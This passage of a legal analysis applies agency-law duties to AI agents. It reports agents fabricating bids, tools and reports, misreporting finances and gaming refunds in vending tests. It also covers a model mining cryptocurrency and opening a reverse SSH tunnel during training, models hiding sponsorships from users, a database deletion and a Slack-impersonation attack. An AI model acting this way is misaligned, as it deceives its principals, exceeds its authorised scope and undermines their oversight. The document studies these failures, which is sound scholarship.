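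Claudius also chose and priced stock badly. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though the six-pack costs $15 online.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay through Venmo, a payment app, into an account it had invented. Anthropic does not say whether anyone tried to pay that way.

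### Better tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, reports much better results. The shop now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and opened branches in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost. It also had a web browser, a system for tracking customers and orders, and a tool for creating payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to make each purchase.

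Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it answered a request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's involvement.

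Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the set-up in their own newsroom, where it did much worse. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### The simulated shop

Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, Vending-Bench 2, with results for more recent models. Each model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

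Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a February 2026 record of $8,017.59. Claude Opus 5 raised it to $11,181.87 in July, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the July record.

Some of the models cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic links this conduct to the record score, but TechFeed explains that Opus 5 set the record while trading alone. It faced rivals in a separate competition, Vending-Bench Arena, where it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

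Andon Labs' Vending-Bench results don't consistently link cheating to higher earnings. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, although it still joined some price cartels. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 also earned less than the earlier Opus 4.7, yet it lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor.

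These results may not carry over to a real shop. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The competition can also encourage ruthlessness. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, the competition's instructions to at least one model included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

The scoring method is flawed because it leaves out unpaid refunds, which a proper account would list as debts. If the shop owes a customer a $5 refund and never pays it, its final balance is $5 higher than if it had paid. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its winning strategies in its own review of the year.

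### Checking the shop against § 8.12

Claudius's instructions called it the "owner" of the vending machine, which would leave it with nobody to account to. But software cannot own anything, so the money and stock must have belonged to Anthropic, Andon Labs or both. That makes the company or companies that owned them the principal for the duty to account.

The duty to keep property separate covers where customers' money goes. A human shopkeeper who told customers to pay into an account that was not the shop's would breach this duty, whether the account was hers or a stranger's. Claudius had nothing to gain from the Venmo account it invented, but if the account name had matched a real person's, the shop could have lost money because customers would have paid that person for its goods. Payment links make this mistake less likely, presumably because ordinary software fills in the account details.

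The duty to keep records requires an agent to write down the names, dates and amounts that a reasonable business would record. Claudius kept notes of its balances and expected cash flow because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. The notes were both its working memory and its books, and they were unreliable. Around 1 April 2025, Claudius began claiming to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Its notes then included a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, which would give an employer reason to check the figures too.

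The first version of the shop also failed to show Claudius what each item had cost when it set prices. Nobody can tell whether a sale made a profit without knowing the item's cost. Showing Claudius the purchase price of everything in stock probably improved the shop's accounts more than the chief executive did.

The duty to render accounts requires the agent to report to the principal. In the later phase, Claudius instead reported to Cash, another AI agent working for the same companies. Cash's figures were also inconsistent. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 difference is trivial for a shop this size, but an employer would still expect a human manager to find and correct the error.

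Selling cubes at a loss does not breach the duty to account in § 8.12 if the books show what the cubes cost and what they sold for. It is bad business, though, and the principal may have other complaints about it.

### A profitable month with a missing payment

The reverse can also happen. Suppose an AI agent runs a similar shop for a month and sells everything it buys. The figures in this ledger are illustrative.

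| Entry | Amount | Evidence | Balance |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Opening balance | | Bank statement | $1,000 |
| Snacks and drinks sold | +$900 | Checkout log | $1,900 |
| Metal cubes sold | +$500 | Payment links | $2,400 |
| Stock bought | −$800 | Supplier invoices | $1,600 |
| "Restocking services" | −$120 | Bank statement only; payee unknown | $1,480 |

The shop made $480, but nobody can say who received the $120 or whether they did any restocking. The bank statement proves only that the money left the account. Under the rule the Nebraska Supreme Court stated in 1937, a human shopkeeper would have to show that she spent the money properly, and would probably owe the principal $120 if she could not.

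The profit does not excuse the agent from accounting for the payment, because the profit belongs to the principal anyway. If the payment bought nothing, the shop should have made $600. By contrast, an agent who buys cubes for $700, sells them for $400 and keeps every invoice has met the duty to account, despite losing $300.

A company that operates an AI agent can owe someone $120, although the AI agent itself cannot. If the company agrees to run a shop on a client's behalf and under the client's control, it is a legal agent and must account to the client, whatever software it uses. The client could ask the company to explain the $120, and it would not be enough to reply that the AI agent had made the payment.

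### Computing power, data and credentials

An AI agent may spend little money and still use a great deal that belongs to its principal. It is doubtful whether § 8.12 of the Restatement covers a password or an hour of computing time. Section 8.05 lists confidential information separately from property, which suggests that "property" may not include everything of value. But a company that uses an AI agent can ask for an account of these things whether or not the Restatement requires one.

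Computing power is the easiest to account for, because cloud hosts already measure it for billing. The account would list the agent's allowance and each job it ran, with the job's purpose and its start and stop times. Suppose a company allows 100 hours of processor time for a market report. The agent lists jobs totalling 62 hours, but the host bills for 92. The other 30 hours may have gone on a job that crashed or on something nobody asked for, and the company should find out which.

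If an AI agent works for two clients through one cloud account, the bill mixes their jobs. The old rule that mixed goods count as the principal's doesn't help, because both clients are principals and neither caused the mixing. A separate cloud account for each client avoids the problem.

Data is harder to account for than money or goods because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company that counted its files afterwards would find none missing, even if the agent had sent them all to a stranger. The account therefore has to show which files the agent opened, what it copied and where the copies went. The storage system can record most of this, but it may not show what the agent wrote into its own notes.

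For credentials, the account would list who issued each one, for what task, what it opens, when it expires, and each time the agent used it. At PocketOS, such a list would have shown that nobody had issued the domain token for work on the test system, but the company would have needed to check the list before the agent used the token.

These resources should go back to the principal when the task is finished. Under § 3.09, an agent's authority can end at a point the agent and principal have agreed on, and a sensible agreement would choose the end of the job. If the market report is done after 92 hours, the agent should not use the remaining eight for something else. The host would release the unused hours, and somebody would delete the copied files and check that they were gone. The issuer would cancel the credentials, since an agent that hands back a password may have kept a copy.

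A shop has no natural end, so its principal would have to choose dates. The principal could ask for accounts every month and take out any cash above what the shop needs for stock. Credentials could expire monthly too, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew them.

A copy of the same model is a poor choice to check the accounts. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A different model may not be enough either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the company's monitoring of seven real vending machines, in which AI models read short stretches of the agents' messages and looked for misconduct. In many cases these monitors lacked the context to determine whether an agent's statement was true. The checker needs its own access to the records of the bank, the cloud host and the storage system.

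### The AI agent's own report

One of Andon Labs' agents, which ran on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool that logged into the company's Amazon account, filled the cart and stopped before the final payment. When an employee asked for details, the agent made up a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. People often trust a detailed account because details are hard for a human to invent on the spot, but a language model can produce them easily.

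Another agent, running on OpenAI's smaller model gpt-oss-20b, was asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent made up a summary with an inspection date, a finding that everything was in order and a link to the full document. It also claimed to have emailed a copy.

Andon Labs says that deception is hard to distinguish from hallucination or forgetfulness, and that the agents usually correct themselves when someone points out an error. The distinction matters a great deal for deciding how to train a model, but much less to a principal who wants to know where $120 went, because a false entry is equally useless whatever caused it.

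During a promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with some of that credit. On those terms, the shop received nothing. In a message to Andon Labs about its finances, the agent still called the $1,000 a "major cash injection". The message may have come before the customer paid with credit, though the report's order suggests it came afterward. A bank statement would show whether any cash had arrived.

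These models are from 2025, but the problem persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. In interviews about its own circumstances, it most often expressed concern that its reports about itself might be unreliable. While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic also found attempts to get into a service illegitimately. These and attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

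Auditors compare a company's books with its bank statements rather than rely on a human treasurer's own reports. The same comparison works for an AI agent if the agent cannot edit the outside record. A log that the agent can rewrite is little better than its own report, since some of the agents at Hugging Face made trial changes to the records of their own work.

Outside records also have gaps. If a customer had sent money to the invented Venmo account, the payment would not have appeared on the shop's bank statement, because it would never have reached the shop. Anthropic would have had to count the stock to find the loss. If the shop bought 30 cans, was paid for 20 and has five left in the fridge, it was never paid for the other five.

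A bank also records how much went to which account, but usually not why. To learn why a payment was made, the principal still needs the agent's explanation, which it can check against an invoice or with the payee. These explanations are sometimes frank, as Opus 4.6's remark about refunds was.

### Properly recorded and still unauthorised

Even with complete accounts, including receipts for the PlayStation, the wine and the fish, the *Wall Street Journal*'s shop would have spent money on things that did not belong in a vending machine.

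An Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a contract fixing the price of a large onion purchase in advance. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions in January and then settle with the shop any difference between that price and the market price. Cash was ready to go ahead until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Accurate records of the contract would not have given an agent authority to make it, because it was illegal.

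Claudius also responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs' agents often gave discounts that their instructions expressly prohibited. A human agent who did that would breach § 8.09 even if she recorded every discount, and her records would help the principal prove the breach.

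Whoever checks the accounts therefore needs the agent's instructions as well as the ledger. The check may also come too late to prevent a loss, since a ledger only records what has already happened. On one of Andon Labs' machines, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The shop lost nothing because a person had to approve the final purchase and no order went through.

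Recording the instruction behind each payment would help, as would using a signed payment authorisation that states what the principal allowed. In the illustrative month, the agent might eventually produce an invoice for the $120 from a real restocking company. The payment would then be traceable, but the principal could still object that its own staff restocked the fridge and that it had never agreed to pay anyone else.

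## Self-dealing by a model and by its provider

A receipt can show that an AI agent bought something for $450 and from whom, but not whether the agent picked that seller to benefit its user or because the seller was paying the agent's provider. Human agents have always had similar opportunities to profit from their position, which is why the law makes them hand over any profit that the principal did not knowingly let them keep.

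### The no-profit rule

The rule goes back to the English case *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee (someone who holds property for another person's benefit) held the lease of Romford market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made the trustee hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease from the landlord. The Lord Chancellor admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the one person in the world who could not have it.

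In *Reading v. Attorney-General* (1951), the principal, the Crown, could not lawfully have earned the money itself. Reading was a British army sergeant in Egypt. Smugglers paid him about £20,000 to sit in uniform on lorries full of illegal spirits, because the police did not search lorries carrying a British sergeant. The army seized the money and Reading sued to get it back. He lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, because he had earned the money through the Crown's uniform, even though the Crown had lost nothing.

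The hardest case is *Boardman v. Phipps*. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a badly run company. He and one of the trust's beneficiaries bought a controlling interest with their own money and reorganised the company. They acted in good faith, and the trust's shares rose in value along with theirs, according to LawProf's case summary, *Boardman v Phipps*. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. Another beneficiary sued for their profit and won. In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), the House of Lords upheld the judgment by three votes to two, because the men had used information and access they got while representing the trust. They could keep a generous allowance for their work.

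The UK Supreme Court confirmed the rule in March 2025. Three people appointed to pursue a business opportunity for their principal pursued it for themselves and made about $170 million, according to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). They had to hand over all but 25%, which they kept, again, as an allowance for their work. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) adds that they had to ask the principal before keeping the profit, even if the principal would have agreed.

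### Why good faith is no defence

Robert Sitkoff, a trust law scholar at Harvard, explains fiduciary duties as an answer to a problem that economists also study, in which a principal gives an agent discretion but cannot fully observe how she uses it. The laptop buyer who received a $300 voucher may have chosen that shop because it was the best, or because she had heard about the vouchers. Her employer cannot tell, and she may not be sure herself. If she could keep the voucher whenever her motives were good, the employer would have to prove that they were bad. A flat ban on keeping such benefits makes her motives irrelevant and removes the temptation.

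The exception for informed consent follows from the same reasoning. The agent knows about the voucher and the employer doesn't, so the law makes her responsible for raising the matter.

The obvious objection is that the rule punishes honest people. Boardman made the trust a good deal of money, and a solicitor who knows about his case might pass up a similar opportunity, leaving the trust poorer. Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) reports that the defendants also argued that the rule is too harsh and wanted to keep any profit they would have made without breaching their duty. In 2005, John Langbein of Yale argued more broadly that courts are much better at finding facts than they were in 1726, so a trustee who can prove that he acted in the beneficiary's best interest should have a defence.

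The usual reply is that a court can't see the effort an agent didn't make. If the trustee in *Keech* could have kept the lease after the landlord's refusal, he would have had little reason to press the landlord to change his mind. The Lord Chancellor expected few leases would then be renewed for children. The allowance for work also makes the rule less harsh. McClean, writing in the *Alberta Law Review*, thinks Canadian courts have, if anything, been too lenient. In *Rukhadze* all seven judges declined to change the law, though three disagreed with the reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*.

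This reply works best when asking for consent is easy. It was harder for Boardman because one of the three trustees was an elderly widow with dementia. A company that sells an AI agent has no such excuse, because it can ask its user on screen at any time.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The best-known case of an AI agent apparently taking its principal's property without permission occurred during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how they built ROME, a model for programming work. ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by running code on servers and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

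Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing calculations for a payment network. The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the violations had occurred while the model was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had issued the commands.

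The report describes two incidents. In one, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer back in past a firewall. In the other, it mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for training. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

The diversion happened, according to the team. The report does not include any logs or say how much computing power was used, how long the mining lasted, whether it produced any coins, or whose wallet they would have gone to. The match between the traffic and the model's commands is good evidence that the model ran the mining software, but not that the idea came from the model. The team built many of its tasks from public code, and somebody could have hidden mining software in it.

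The report calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of training. "Instrumental" suggests that coins were a means to some other goal of the model, but the report gives no evidence of what that goal would be.

### A self without a purse

A human engineer who mined coins on her employer's processors would clearly breach § 8.05 of the Restatement, because she would be using the principal's property for her own purposes. She would have to hand over the coins even if the machines had been idle. But ROME cannot own a wallet or spend a coin, and the report does not identify anyone else who stood to receive any.

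Section 8.05 requires a purpose and someone who holds it, but not greed or bad faith. A court can infer both the purpose and its holder from a human engineer's conduct. People don't install mining software for no reason, so if she wasn't mining for the company, she was mining for herself or for someone she knew. The inference fails for a model, because training can produce behaviour that serves nobody. ROME may have run mining commands only because similar commands were common in the text it learned from.

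As written, § 8.05 fits ROME only if a court assumes a motive that is in doubt. A slightly different rule, that an AI agent may use its principal's resources only for its principal's purposes, would fit without any finding of motive. On the facts in the report, ROME would have broken that rule. The rule is very close to the duty under § 8.09 to stay within the mandate, which also applied to the attack on Hugging Face more easily than the loyalty rules did.

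Section 8.05 would add a claim to the profits, but these may be small. Suppose an AI agent mines for ten hours on 200 processors that cost $2 an hour each, and earns $500 in cryptocurrency. The company has lost $4,000 of computing time, so it would rather recover its loss than the agent's gain. It would also need to find someone to recover the money from.

A model can also put something else ahead of its principal's interests without anyone paying it or its provider to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an AI agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical machines, and the agent picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals, a value the agent absorbed in training. The user might share that value, but she did not ask the agent to make a donation.

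*AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* simulated recruitment in 24 occupations, with a language model choosing the shortlist. Candidates who had used the same model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own writing cut this bias by more than half. The bias gives the employer a worse shortlist and does not benefit the model, but the model's provider might gain if applicants heard about it and bought subscriptions.

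In both examples, a court could find disloyalty from the effect on the principal alone, without deciding what the model wanted. But that would bring the duty of loyalty closer to a duty to do the job well. An agent who overlooks the cheaper phonograph by accident costs her principal as much as one who rejects it on principle, yet agency law has always treated the two differently.

### The $450 purchase

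A provider, unlike a model, can gain money for itself, which makes its conflicts of interest much more familiar. In Riedl and Desai's main example, a user tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

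The agent did not break the express limit, but it arguably exceeded its implied authority, because someone who sets a maximum price usually still wants to pay less. Riedl and Desai suggest that getting the best price is part of what a shopper implicitly asks for. But their main point is that a human agent who did this would have breached her duty of loyalty, even if the user was happy with the purchase.

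Suppose the seller pays the provider $15 for the sale. If the provider is the user's legal agent, it must hand the $15 over to her. She would still have paid $435 in effect, $10 more than she needed to, so she would do better to claim her whole loss of $25. Now suppose the only offer was at $450 and the provider collected its $15 anyway. The user has lost nothing and could not have earned the commission herself, but under the strict rule the provider still owes her the $15, just as Reading owed his earnings to the Crown.

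All of this depends on the provider being a legal agent. A company that undertakes to shop for a user, under her control, looks a lot like one, even if its terms deny it. The provider's better argument is that it only supplied a tool and the user did her own shopping, much as the Ninth Circuit held that it was Comet's users who entered Amazon's site. That argument is weaker when the provider takes money to influence which product the tool picks.

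A provider or deployer can already exert such influence through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Riedl and Desai note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. A hidden instruction to favour certain sellers could therefore outrank the user's wish for a low price.

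This order of priority is reasonable for an assistant that openly works for a shop, since customers don't expect a shop's salesman to recommend a competitor. OpenAI's rules included an example in which such an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own. The same priorities become a problem when they govern an AI agent that the user believes is shopping for her. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant stay on the buyer's side, and that a brand that wants to sell run its own agent with a clearly disclosed commercial role. Section 8.03 of the Restatement similarly bars an agent from acting for the other side of the principal's transaction.

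### What models do when somebody sponsors them

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models would favour a sponsor over the user. The broadest, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. The system prompt encouraged them to favour a few sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost roughly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

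Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The researchers then varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare) and the customer's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), and fitted an equation to the choices:

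log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α measures how far a model leans towards the sponsor to begin with. β measures the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost as a share of her wealth, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $600 is 0.3% of the wealth of a customer with $200,000, but 60% of the wealth of a customer with $1,000. On a $1,200 ticket, raising the commission from 1% to 20% raises the company's income from $12 to $240.

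Most models responded to the customer's cost. They responded much less consistently to the commission, although some already chose the sponsor so often that they could hardly choose it more. A human salesman would probably push harder for a $240 commission than for a $12 one. The models seem mostly to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors, regardless of the commission's size. If that is right, the conflict of interest lies in the instructions the company wrote, and a court could find it by reading them.

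In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that nobody had sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored alternative every time. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight in any model's replies. When the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. An agent has a duty under § 8.11 to pass on material facts, so a human travel agent could breach her duties through such omissions without saying anything false.

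*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53%. GPT-4o recommended it less often than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in between. The exact rates deserve some caution. The first attempt gave a rate of 4.7% because the model grading the answers was running out of space before it could give a verdict.

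They also found an easy remedy: when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1% for the ten models and to zero for the other two. The table shows both fares to the model and the user before the model makes its recommendation. But the people who most need this remedy are the least likely to know about it, and a user has no chance to try it if her AI agent buys without showing her anything.

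In a final test, the users were in financial distress and the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The test counted replies by keyword search, so it also counted any that warned against a lender, but a manual check suggested that these were rare. Many human brokers would refuse such an instruction, or at least hesitate.

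### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose, whereas the flight experiments measured what models recommend. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

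| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

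The last column gives the share of books that readers named as promoted which really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Placing the sponsored books first made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled the rate at which readers chose them. The five models did not differ significantly. Hidden persuasion was less effective but still worked much better than the search engine, and very few readers noticed it.

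The readers were probably not much worse off. The books were free, and because the sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. When offered $1 instead of the book, the readers whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. If only losses mattered in law, little would be wrong here. The no-profit rule fits this situation because it applies even without a loss and whether or not the principal notices.

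These experiments also bear on whether an agent's motives can be proved. Sitkoff's explanation of the rule depends on motives being hard to verify, and nobody can rerun a human agent's decision without the bribe. With a model, an engineer can delete the line about sponsors from the system prompt, repeat the purchase 100 times and count how often the model still chooses the $450 seller. Langbein's proposal to let fiduciaries prove that they acted properly therefore looks more practical for software than it did for trustees. But the provider holds the system prompt and the records, so without a court order or an outside auditor, the user knows as little about her AI agent's reasons as the child in *Keech* knew about the trustee's.

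### Proposals for loyal AI

Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner proposed in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers treat loyalty as a goal of its own, alongside fairness and privacy. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. They consider ways to achieve this that range from leaving it to the market to strict regulation. The market might help, since people would presumably prefer a loyal assistant if they could recognise one, but the e-book experiment suggests that they usually can't.

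*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, focuses more on organisations that already owe fiduciary duties, such as a financial adviser that automates part of its service. Under its procedure, the designer studies the setting, identifies the principals and works out what is in their best interests before building a system that serves those interests loyally and with proper care. Identifying the principals would expose the problem in the $450 purchase before anybody wrote any code, because the designer would have to name either the shopper or the seller.

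Riedl and Desai want developers to train models to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. A loyal model would put its user's interests first except where that would break the law. They point out that helpfulness does not ensure loyalty, because the agent that paid $450 was helpful by ordinary standards. Their proposal would address the phonograph and animal examples, where the disloyalty came from training.

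Training is a less promising answer to a provider's hidden deal. A loyal model would have to disregard its provider's instruction, and the provider, which trains the model, has the least reason to want this. Instructions to favour the user are not reliable either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most favoured the customer more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of cases.

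Taking away the provider's commission would be more direct. It would not require a theory of what a model values or an inspection of its training, and a provider that could not keep the money would lose that reason to write the instruction. The main weakness is that providers can benefit without receiving a commission. A provider might own the shop, or want to please a seller that rents computing power from it. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a profit, as they have done for human fiduciaries since *Keech*.

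### Consent in the terms of service

A provider would probably answer that its users had agreed to this. Most terms of service could include a sentence saying that the company may receive payments from partners and that these may affect recommendations. The no-profit rule has an exception for a principal's "fully informed consent" (Macfarlanes, *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*), so the question is whether agreeing to such a sentence counts as that consent.

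The sentence that the user accepted months earlier seems too vague to count as consent under § 8.06 of the Restatement. The material facts are that the AI agent had a $425 offer in its records when it paid $450, and that the provider had a deal with the $450 seller. She could not have learned either fact from that sentence, and it does not describe a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect. A user might expect sponsored products in a list of results, but it is harder to believe that she expected her AI agent to pass over an identical item at a lower price.

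The courts in *Boardman* looked at what people had actually understood. A judgment reproduced in vLex's *Phipps v Boardman* quotes Boardman's letters with one of the trustees, Mrs Noble. She approved of his plan but asked where the money would come from, and supposed it would be the trust's. He wrote back that he and Tom Phipps had made the offer personally, and she did not reply. He never wrote to the third trustee. Boardman's personal letter answered Mrs Noble's question and told her far more than most users learn from terms of service, but he still had to give up his profit.

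Under *Rukhadze*, a provider can't defend itself by arguing that users would have agreed if it had asked them. Easterbrook and Fischel, who treat fiduciary duties as ordinary contract terms, would be more receptive to that argument. A user with a free shopping agent might sensibly accept sometimes overpaying by $25 if the alternative is a $200-a-year subscription. But even on their theory, the provider has to offer her that bargain, and she can't compare the two prices unless she knows both.

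Better labels would help less than one might hope. In the e-book experiment, readers who were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time. That alone doesn't prove that they failed to consent, because an informed person may simply like the book. But when the researchers later explained the experiment in full, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had been warned. The warning had evidently left out something that mattered to at least some of them.

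Labels are also much less useful when an AI agent browses for the user, because the user never sees them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents tend to penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour products that the platform endorses. A seller could therefore gain more by paying for an endorsement than for an honestly labelled advertisement.

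To satisfy § 8.06, the user would probably have to consent at the time of the purchase. Before paying, the AI agent could tell her that the same item costs $425 elsewhere and that the provider will earn $15 if she buys it for $450. She might accept, for instance because the more expensive seller delivers sooner. Most people would choose the cheaper one, and the deal would then be worth very little to the provider. A provider that finds this unacceptable can present its software as a sales agent for the shops that pay it, and users can decide whether to let such an agent use their credit card.

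Consumer law applies even if no court treats a provider as a fiduciary. Wu and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, already considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments determine the order. That would require the provider to disclose its deal with the seller, but not to hand over the $15.

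## Model rules and payment mandates that write authority down

A user who has to approve every purchase gains little by delegating the shopping. The alternative is to write down in advance what the AI agent may do. Developers already publish rules they train their models to follow, and payment companies are working on signed authorisations that a shop's or bank's software can check before any payment is made.

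### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revises it regularly. The version of 27 October 2025 still ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users', an order it calls the "chain of command". Text that the model comes across while working, such as a web page, has no authority unless OpenAI, a developer or a user gives it some.

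Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same questions for Claude models, with fewer fixed rules. It calls Anthropic, the business that deploys Claude and the user "principals", whom Claude should trust in roughly that order. A business may restrict what Claude does for its users but may not turn Claude against them. A human agent can also act for two principals in one transaction, but she has to tell each of them about the other. Users of AI products often can't see the deploying business's instructions.

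The rules on scope come closest to agency law. Under the Model Spec, a model that works alone on a long task should have an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the costs and side effects it may cause, and the points at which it must stop for approval. The scope lapses unless somebody renews it. If the model delegates work to other AI agents, their scope can be no broader than its own, the same limit § 3.15 of the Restatement places on subagents. The automatic lapse is stricter than agency law, which lets the parties agree on an end date but doesn't require one.

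Anthropic wants Claude to stay within what its principals have asked and authorised. If Claude meets an obstacle such as a refused permission, it should be wary of concluding that the limit doesn't apply to it, and it may report that it cannot do the task as specified. Claude should treat an approval passed on by another AI agent only as a report that somebody approved. The agent that attacked Hugging Face after another agent posted "GO" ran on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's constitution, which covers only Claude, did not apply to it, but its conduct would have broken this rule.

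OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model doing agentic work should fill in details its instructions leave out, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is close to implied authority, with more emphasis on the damage a wrong guess can do. Anthropic's constitution adds that the moment before a destructive step is usually when asking a human is most worth the delay. That advice had been public for three months when an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database.

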